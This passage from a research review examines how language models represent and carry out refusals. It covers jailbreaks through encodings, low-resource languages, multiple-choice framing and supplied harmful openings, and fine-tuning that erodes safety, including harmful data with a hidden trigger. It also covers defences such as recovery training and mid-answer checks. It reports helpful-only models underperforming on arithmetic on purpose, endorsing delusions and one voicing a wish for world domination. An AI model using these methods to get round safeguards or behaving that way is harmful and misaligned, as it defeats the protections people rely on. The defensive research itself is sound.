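A shared core could produce these results. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a core part and a specific part, each of length 1, with all the parts at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, which is in the observed range. Adding any of the directions strengthens the core, so each one causes refusals of every kind. But if a request activates the core and its own category's part, removing another category's direction takes away only half of the core. Removing the average of all 11 directions takes away the whole core, because averaging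 shrinks the specific parts but not the core.

The small effect of removing the general safety direction is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Arditi and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since Arditi and colleagues used only plainly harmful ones. Joad and colleagues also report that removing this direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of the other kinds remained, but that doesn't fit well with the table, where the same removal reversed at most 14.1% of refusals. The claim that adding different directions has similar effects is therefore better supported than any exact figure for the effect of removing one.

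### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

To test whether models represent harm separately from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used both kinds. The harmless requests that were refused included a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, and read the activations at two points: the last token of the user's request and the last of the markers after it.

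At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. The question about options had activations like those of other harmless requests, although the model went on to refuse it. By the last marker, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same question now resembled harmful requests that the model refused. Subtracting averages at the two points gave a harm direction and a refusal direction, whose average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

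Adding the harm direction could also cause refusals. In Llama 3, it made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. It was much less effective in the other two models, so a stronger harm signal evidently doesn't always lead to a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harm and refusal directions have different effects. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harm direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

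This is good evidence that the directions do different things and that the harm direction influences the model's judgement. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement. Adding the refusal direction seems to push the model towards negative words such as "No", which was already the right answer for a harmless request. Subtracting it pushes the model towards "Certainly", the right answer for a harmful one. This effect on word choice could have hidden a change in the model's judgement.

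Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were very similar across types of harm, while harm directions varied more. In Qwen 2, for example, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other types of harm, while the average for the harm direction was 0.6. This seems to contradict Joad and colleagues, who found cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between refusal directions. The most likely explanation is that Joad and colleagues' categories covered a much wider range, including requests that were merely incomplete or impossible. The directions for their safety categories were indeed more similar to one another than to the rest. But the two teams used different models and prompts, and nobody has run both analyses on the same ones.

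### What base models already have

Arditi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or uses one that already exists. They took the direction from each of four chat models and measured its cosine similarity with the corresponding base model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They suggest that the direction already exists in the base model and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

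This experiment only measured a correlation, because the researchers didn't add or remove the direction in the base models. In a base model, the direction could represent dangerous subjects without any tendency to refuse. This would be expected if the direction partly represents harm, since base models are trained on a lot of text about crime and violence.

According to Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models also refuse a substantial share of harmful requests, and that refusal directions from chat models carry over to base models. This fits with the harm avoidance that Askell and colleagues saw in prompted base models.

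Fine-tuning therefore probably strengthens and redirects an existing response. It seems to add a more reliable connection between recognising harm and refusing, and part of that connection forms at the markers between the request and the answer. When Zhao and colleagues left out the markers after the user's message, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 points. A base model's training is unlikely to have taught it anything special about those markers, so their effect on refusal must come largely from later training.

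### A second meaning of shallow

Qi and colleagues call safety shallow when training has changed only the first few tokens of an answer. Safety can also be shallow in the sense that refusal depends on very little inside the model. A model that could return to a refusal at any point in an answer, but always through the same direction, would be deep by Qi and colleagues' definition but would still lose its refusals if that direction were removed.

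The strongest evidence for this second kind of shallowness is that changing one direction among thousands can switch refusal on or off. But many parts of a model may contribute to one direction, so this doesn't show that only a few parts are involved. Arditi and colleagues examined individual parts in only one model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen. They picked the eight attention heads (units that carry information from one token to another) that contributed most to the refusal direction. When they added a string that defeats refusals, these heads shifted their attention away from the harmful request and contributed much less. The researchers tested only one such string and did not show that the eight heads were enough to produce a refusal.

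The work these papers cite is mixed on whether refusal depends on a small mechanism. Arditi and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that removing a small set of neurons and other components weakened a model's safety but left it useful. Joad and colleagues, however, cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. A model with such backups would depend less on any single part than a test of its usual behaviour suggests.

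A more hopeful reading of the same evidence is that the model's representation of harm is deep and only its link to behaviour is weak. The main support comes from Zhao and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, until the models accepted new harmful requests. The harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed. On this reading, safety training only has to make a model act more reliably on the harm it already represents.

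However, the refusal representation also changed little in that experiment, so it isn't clear where the connection broke, or whether the later stages of these models were using either signal. Detecting harm in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information.

Models also sometimes fail to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the refused harmless requests as harmless, which supports the earlier evidence that models often over-refuse despite having the right information. Of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, it identified 93.9% in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen 2. The two newer models may therefore have accepted many of these requests because they did not recognise the harm. Some persuasive rewordings also led the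 models to represent harmful requests as harmless. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra's *Minionese* (2026), a study of 18 languages, found that harm often remained readable in the activations when models complied, but that the signal faded in some of the languages with the least training data.

Changing the format of a dangerous question can keep the refusal signal from forming, even when the subject is unchanged and the model knows the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. For open-ended questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused, its activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the cosine was only about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts,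 and the model answered them correctly about as often as questions it never refused. The results for Qwen3 8B were similar but much weaker. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't separately measure whether the models recognised the danger, which is different from knowing the answer. The multiple-choice format may have weakened that recognition too, or the model may have registered the danger without acting on it.

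## Why do refusals fail under unusual prompts and after further training?

In many jailbreaks, as in the multiple-choice questions that Epifantsev and colleagues tested, a person would see at once what the prompt asks for, but the model doesn't refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced such failures to two features of training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Further training can also make a chat model stop refusing, even when the prompt is ordinary.

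### Two causes of jailbreaks

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives can compete when a prompt sets them against one another, usually by adding harmless-looking instructions that the model would break by refusing. Training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to follow them. Once the model has begun a cooperative answer, its training in text prediction also makes it more likely to continue that way.

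Suppose a model scores refusing a plain request 3 points higher than complying, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts score gaps into probabilities. The model then complies $\sigma(-3) \approx 5\%$ of the time. Adding an instruction that only a compliant answer can satisfy reduces the gap by 2 points, which raises compliance to 27%. A second instruction with the same effect raises it to 73%, although either instruction alone would have left refusal more likely.

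Refusals can also fail because of mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and carry out a request in a form it has never seen refused. Greater ability can make this worse. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of them, mostly because it couldn't read them, and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%.

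In the main test, the researchers presented 32 harmful requests in 30 different ways. They took or adapted the requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They then tried the three most successful ways on 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had both refused when asked plainly. They sorted the answers by hand.

| Share of harmful requests answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
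|---|---|---|
| 32 requests, asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| 32 requests, most successful method | 94% | 84% |
| 32 requests, at least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |
| 317 requests, at least one of three methods | 96% | 99% |

The most successful methods combined several weaker ones, as the example with two instructions suggests. The 100% figures are less surprising given how many methods were tried. If each of 28 methods worked independently on 20% of requests, the chance that at least one would work on a given request is $1 - 0.8^{28} \approx 99.8\%$. These rows measure how often a persistent attacker could get an answer on the forbidden topic, even an inaccurate one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models several times, so the rates describe older models.

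The evidence for competing objectives comes from testing small changes to the jailbreak methods. One method prompted GPT-4 to begin its reply cooperatively and worked on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the researchers substituted a neutral greeting. Another discouraged the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25%, but on none when they reversed its instructions. The prompts were still long and odd after these changes, so oddness alone can't explain the successes. There were only 32 requests, though, so the first drop was from seven successes to two. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because nobody outside the companies could check what the safety data covered.

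Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play jailbreak failed on it, but it also refused a harmless request presented as role play, and other jailbreaks still worked. The training seems to have taught the model to avoid a type of prompt rather than to avoid harm.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. More capable models can read requests in more forms, so safety training has to cover more, and a filter weaker than the model it protects will miss requests that only the model can read. This argument is convincing, but their case that competing objectives are built into training is weaker. They pointed out that InstructGPT's objective includes a KL penalty and a reward for predicting pretraining text, so training always trades safety off against these terms. But the trade-off can still favor safety almost entirely,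 as it does in the exact solution to the RLHF objective when the reward for refusing is large.

### Refusals in other languages

Languages are a good test of mismatched generalisation, because a model can learn a language in pretraining even if its safety data barely covers it. In July 2026, Ifebi and colleagues published results for 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. Tier 1 includes English and Chinese, Tier 2 Arabic and Korean, Tier 3 Hindi and Swahili, and Tier 4 Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic.

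After plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the requests in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4, the average failure rate was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for many languages. Aya's lower rate may mean that training on more languages helps, but Aya differs from the other two models in many other ways.

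The researchers also altered the translated requests, for example by changing the script or translating only part of the sentence. With plain translation, this gave four versions per language. The table shows the share of combinations of language and version in which each model mostly refused:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
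| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

All three models change sharply between Tiers 2 and 3. But Tier 3 has only four languages, so 31% is just 5 of 16 combinations, and one unusual language could change the figure a lot. The results also depend on more than the amount of training data. The effect of changing the script varied greatly between languages, and for some it led to more refusals than the original English did.

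These rates count every coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. A model that misread a machine-translated request and gave a harmless answer would count as having failed. This probably inflates the figures most in Tier 4, where the models understand least.

The harm signal in the models' activations helps to show whether a model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and failed to refuse. In Tier 3, a classifier trained on this signal had an AUROC of at least 0.85 even under conditions where the models seldom refused, as mismatched generalisation predicts. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 (chance level) in the later layers, so the models may not have registered the harm at all. Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which the harm signal was strong enough and the model then suppressed the refusal. However, they didn't test causation by altering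 the activations, and all three models are small.

A developer who tests only in English could release a model that is much less safe for speakers of other languages without knowing it.

### How harmless training can undo refusals

Further training affects everyone who uses the resulting model, whereas an unusual prompt affects one conversation. Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job without intending to change what it refuses.

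In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data for one pass. Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly, a second instruction dataset, had a slightly smaller effect on both. They followed Meta's official recipe for Llama, so careless settings can't fully explain the loss of safety, although more aggressive settings generally made it worse.

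They suggested two causes. The model might forget its safety training because the new data does nothing to maintain refusals. Or the new examples might shift the balance from harmlessness toward helpfulness, because the assistant does as it is told in all of them. Some refusals, such as those of requests about fraud and malware, weakened more than most in both models and on every dataset, perhaps because the original safety data had covered those subjects less well. Adding safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to about 20%.

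In the 2024 study of shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues looked at where in an answer such changes occur. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples and measured its harmfulness rate as training went on. The rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions moved furthest from the original chat model's at the first few tokens. If refusals depend mostly on a refusal prefix, training has to change very little to remove them.

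Harmless data had much less predictable effects in the same study. Training on summaries of conversations raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. After training on mathematics problems, the rates were 3.3% for Llama and 2.9% for Gemma. Some combinations of model and data are evidently fairly safe, and a theory of why refusals fail should also account for these cases.

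### Why unrelated training reaches refusal

It is puzzling that further training on mathematics problems or ordinary instructions affects refusal at all. If refusal depends on only a few directions in a space of billions of weights, an unrelated update should barely move the weights along those directions. For a random update to $n$ weights, the expected share of its squared length that lies in $d$ given directions is $d/n$. If refusal depends on ten directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that share is about one part in 700 million.

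Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation based on curvature. Even if training starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions, it may not stay there, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Imagine a model with two weights, $a$ for the new task and $b$ for refusal. Both start at zero, and the loss on the new task is

$$L = -a - ab$$

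At first, only changing $a$ lowers the loss, so training leaves $b$ alone. Once $a$ has grown, increasing $b$ lowers the loss too. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage to refusal is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive refusal is to $b$, then it is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda t^4}{8}$$

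Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checked early would see almost nothing wrong.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result for early training. The damage grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the curvature of the new task bends training towards the sensitive directions. They call the damage inevitable, but their proof assumes that $\gamma$ is above zero. Measuring the curvature involved takes too much computing to be practical. In the toy model, refusal would be unaffected without the $ab$ term.

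Their main experiments compare finished models, so they don't test the fourth-power law. A judge model scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harm. Some models had all their weights trained. Others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
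|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score was 0.01 lower after LoRA training on two of the harmless datasets. Training on mathematics data damaged Qwen more than training on the other harmless data did, but it damaged Llama less. The overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions mostly distinguished the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA.

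A competing explanation is that the damage occurs near the model's output. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. The damage was similar whether they chose examples at random or chose those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety, so such conflict can't be necessary. Earlier work had attributed the damage to a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients.

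They then looked for the refusal inside one model by applying its final prediction step to the activations at each layer $\ell$. This gives every token a logit $z_\ell$ before the model has finished its computation. Their measure was

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals and $\mathcal{C}$ a set typical of compliance. If the highest refusal logit is 12 and the highest compliance logit is 10, the margin is 2 and refusal leads. After harmless training, the refusal logits still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

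Swapping activations between the safe and damaged versions of the model showed that the late layers controlled whether it refused. This may explain why the model in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment stopped refusing even though its signals of harm and refusal survived. The failure seems to occur in the late layers, where the model turns those signals into words.

A few safety examples restored refusals, and supplying a refusal prefix cut the success rate by 50% without any training. Guo and colleagues take both as signs that the model's knowledge of harm was intact. The change in the late layers is better evidence than the prefix result, which is weak support because a refusal prefix also makes base models with no safety training mostly safe.

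In both accounts, safety depends on few directions in the weights, but the accounts differ on where the sensitivity comes from. Springer and colleagues assume it is high when fine-tuning begins. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers, and that harmless training then raised it again in the last layer by a factor of 11. For science questions, it rose by a factor of only 1.2, and accuracy fell by about 10%. Neither account yet predicts which harmless dataset will damage which model.

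### Is the removal of refusal shallow too?

Some researchers deliberately remove a model's refusals so that they can measure how much it knows about subjects like dangerous biology. Models altered this way are called helpful-only models. The August 2026 study *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined several existing ones, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and of Qwen, and trained new ones by rewarding compliance with harmful requests.

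Removing refusals often left other signs of safety training behind. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. Both it and one of the Qwen models complied with others, but often called their answers inappropriate when the user asked about them afterwards. The new models that the researchers trained did the same. This suggests that compliance training changed whether the models carried out a request, but not how they described right and wrong.

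Regret is an ambiguous sign, though, because asking whether a harmful answer was appropriate invites an apology, and a model could apologize because apologies are common in such conversations. The researchers also searched the activations of their Qwen models for negative emotions that were not expressed in the answers. Signals associated with guilt and desperation were stronger after harmful requests than after harmless ones, but were generally weaker than those associated with calm.

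Removing refusals went too far in other respects. Most of the existing models obeyed other system prompts but kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, so they weren't simply following instructions. Some gave disturbing answers to innocent questions, and one Qwen-based model expressed a wish for world domination. The effects of training in English also carried over to Chinese. The change was shallow in that it left the model inconsistent, but it extended beyond the requests used in training.

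The models did better when they were also trained on questions about a written description of a helpful-only character, sometimes along with synthetic documents based on that description. These models expressed less regret and were more likely to refuse when the system prompt asked them to. They still tended to endorse users' delusions, and those trained on the documents sometimes did badly on arithmetic tests on purpose. Training a consistent character seems to generalise more broadly than rewarding one behaviour, and the same may be true of training a model to refuse.

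In one side experiment, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, and harmful compliance stayed low, unlike in the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Newer models may retain refusals better, but the data also differed. In another, some base models often refused harmful requests after instruction tuning only on harmless mathematics. Refusals that survive fine-tuning may therefore come partly from pretraining.

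### Did the models learn the intended values?

*Inner misalignment* means that a model has learned a different aim from the one its training rewarded, and that the two lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, argues that jailbreaks are an example. The rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm is simple and appears throughout human writing. Developers train for it heavily, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it. The essay argues that if models easily learned human values, they should have learned this one. Yet they stop following the rule when a request arrives in another language or format, a change that wouldn't fool a person who understood it.

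Several readers of the essay disagreed. They argued that some jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, and that a well-meaning assistant can be gullible. Other jailbreaks get the model to play a different character, so the usual assistant might keep its values while that character answers. One commenter noted that some inputs also defeat people and secure computer systems, and that what matters is how hard those inputs are to find. The essay's author replied that a system that lets another character take over so easily is still unsafe, whatever the assistant's values.

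The essay relies on the claim that models detect harm in a request and still comply. The measurements only partly support this, since Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 3 and Qwen 2 often failed to detect the harm in requests they accepted. Results from the Tier 3 languages support the claim better, since models in those languages often detected harm and answered anyway.

Refusals may instead fail because safety training covered too few kinds of request. This explanation is close to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalisation, and it fits the results for languages and formats. It explains less well why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals of plain English requests, which safety training covered thoroughly, but a rival aim doesn't explain that either. The most likely explanation is that these models learned a habit of refusing certain recognisable requests, and that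 this habit depends only loosely on their ability to judge harm. The habit is narrower than the value developers intended, but it isn't evidence that the model is pursuing a different aim.

Both readings imply that training covered too little, but they differ on what the model learned from the part it did cover. Training on some kinds of unusual prompt and testing on quite different ones would help to decide between them. Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests in each of ten forms, and its developer trains against five of them until the rate in those five falls to 5%. If the rate in the other five also falls to 5%, the model has learned something general and needed only wider coverage. If it stays at 40%, the model has learned five exceptions. Researchers would also have to test harmless requests in the same ten forms, because a model that refused anything odd would produce the same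 low rates. Claude v1.3's refusal of all role play looks like a learned exception, but there are no measurements from before that training for comparison.

Another test would be to strengthen the model's internal signal that a request is harmful in cases where it complies. If refusals returned across languages and formats, the model would already have a general link between harm and refusal, and the original failure would have been in recognizing the harm. If the signal was strong and the model still complied, the link would be missing or too weak. A model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning can be compared with a base model trained on the same harmless data. If both needed the same number of examples to learn to refuse, it would be hard to argue that the first model had kept anything from its safety training.

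## Can training make refusal deeper?

Ordinary safety training includes almost no examples in which a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses. Researchers can add such examples to the training data. Other remedies limit how much later training changes the model's first words, make the model reassess its answer partway through, or have it write down a decision before it replies.

### Practising recovery from a harmful start

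Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples from 256 harmful requests. For each request $x$ they collected a refusal $r$ from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer $h$ from a copy of the model whose refusals they had removed. A recovery example contains the request, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and then the refusal. Training lowers

$$-\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

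The first average counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second average covers harmless requests $x'$ from Alpaca, with answers $y'$ that the original chat model wrote, and preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

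About half of the safety examples therefore demonstrate a recovery. These are the attack success rates before and after the extra training:

| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual settings for drawing tokens (the same 330 requests as before) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

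The model's predictions also moved further from the base model's in the later parts of harmful answers, as deeper alignment requires. The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model on general instructions, down from 51.8%.

The training examples covered only supplied openings, but the improvement extends to other failures. Optimised text still defeated the refusals about a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning on openly harmful examples could still remove them. Harmless fine-tuning weakened them less than before.

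### Harmful text later in an answer

Recovery examples are designed for harmful text at the start of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested inserting a short piece of harmful text at a random point inside a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B then answered harmfully more than 75% of the time, even though many of these answers had begun with a proper refusal.

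This complicates the claim that the first words of a response decide whether the model refuses. In ordinary use they usually do, because nothing later contradicts them. When later text does contradict them, the model seems to follow the most recent text. As with supplied openings, this matters only where someone can control the model's output.

The paper's remedy is to train recovery from the worst of several points. For each example, the researchers put 50 tokens of a harmful answer at 32 random positions in the refusal. At each position they calculated

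$$\Phi = H - R$$

where $H$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the next part of the harmful answer, and $R$ is the same average for the likeliest of four stock refusals. Suppose that at one position the typical token probability is 0.6 for the harmful text and 0.1 for the best refusal. Then $\Phi = \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.1 \approx 1.79$. At another position the two are 0.5 and 0.4, and $\Phi \approx 0.22$. The researchers would train the model to refuse from the first position, where it is most inclined to continue.

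They compared this with recovery from a harmful start and with further training on ordinary refusals, using the same safety data for all three. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text:

| Extra training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
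| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Qi and colleagues compared their model only with the original. The first row is a useful check on their work because it shows that more refusal examples of the usual kind don't help, so the improvement must come from the recoveries.

Each method did best on the kind of failure it was trained on. On Gemma 2 9B, recovery from the start beat the newer method at every length of harmful opening. It also cut the success rate for text inside a refusal from 76.6% to 18.4%, so the training partly carried over. Under every method, success rates rose with the amount of harmful text.

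Training the model to recover from the worst point also lowered the success rate of attacks using computer-optimised text from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. The comparison was with the original Llama model, so it doesn't show an advantage over simpler recovery training. Training included a term for ordinary requests, but the main experiments measured only attack success, so it is hard to know whether the added safety made the model less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

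### Protecting the first words during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also tried to keep customers' fine-tuning from removing refusals. If the damage occurs mainly in the first few tokens, a developer can limit how far those tokens' probabilities move. For a customer's example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the constrained loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \ln \sigma\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

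where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. It resembles the DPO loss, but it works on one token at a time and has no rejected answer. A larger $\beta_t$ holds position $t$ closer to the original model.

The gradient shows how. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio inside the logarithm, which is how many times likelier the token has become. The gradient at position $t$ is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

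$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $\rho_t$ is 1, so $w_t$ is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become 100 times as likely, $w_t$ is 0.77 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, but only 0.0002 if $\beta_t$ is 2. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Fine-tuning can therefore change most of an answer freely, but the training signal on the first five tokens shrinks quickly as they become more likely.

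These are the attack success rates after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 7B, ordinary | Gemma 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger (tested with it) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
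| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned most of what the harmless data taught. Llama scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on summarisation, though its accuracy on mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma's scores did not drop on either task.

Because the constraint mainly affects five tokens, its large effect is further evidence that these models' refusals depend on their openings. However, the constraint does not make refusal deeper, and it works only when the developer runs the fine-tuning, as when customers submit data through a company's service. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead.

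### Judging the answer again partway through

Recovery training becomes less effective as harmful openings get longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplied the first 500 tokens of harmful answers to a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Developers would need ever longer training examples to keep up with longer openings.

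Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse less when the fixed markers that introduce the assistant's answer are missing. In Any-Depth Alignment, Zhang and colleagues later inserted these markers again in the middle of an answer, as if a new answer were about to begin, without changing the model's weights.

In the first version, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues. When given 100 harmful tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests. With the repeated check, it refused more than 95%, even after 500 tokens.

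The second version uses a simple classifier that reads the activations at the inserted markers and stops the answer if they indicate harm, without waiting for the model to write anything. The researchers trained one for each model on about 600,000 samples from harmful and harmless conversations. The classifiers were more than 99.5% accurate on new samples, and they did consistently better at the markers than at the last token of the answer itself. They stopped nearly all the harmful continuations at every length tested, up to 2,500 tokens, and flagged almost no harmless answers. This version cut the average success rate of several kinds of automated jailbreak prompt from more than 50% to less than 3%.

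The first version worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, while the classifier still caught nearly everything. This fits the evidence that some models detect harm without acting on it. The classifier's success isn't quite the model's own, because the model would continue after detecting harm if the classifier didn't stop it.

Both versions depend on the operator, who can leave the checks out. An answer could also contain nearly 100 tokens of harmful text before the first check, unless the operator holds the text back until that check is complete.

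### Deciding before answering

A developer can put something more useful in an answer's opening instead of weakening the opening's influence. For example, Ma and colleagues train a model to begin with a written assessment and a decision. They designed their method, ShallowDefend, for conversations in which someone spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages, so that a cooperative reply seems natural by the time the harm becomes clear.

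A written decision makes the reward very simple. The researchers built each training conversation from a request they already knew to be harmful or harmless, so no judge has to read the reply. In the last turn, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the decision is correct and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition about the reply prevents a model from earning the reward by writing only its decision. The reward doesn't check that the reply follows the decision. Ma and colleagues relied instead on the finding that replies were always safe after a forced decision to refuse, and they scored the finished models on their replies alone.

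The table compares the original models, the same models with only an instruction to use the new format, and the models after training. The first column gives the average over five sets of multi-turn tests, and the second gives the results for jailbreaks by human testers.

| Model | Safe answers, average | Safe answers, human testers | Harmless *XSTest* questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
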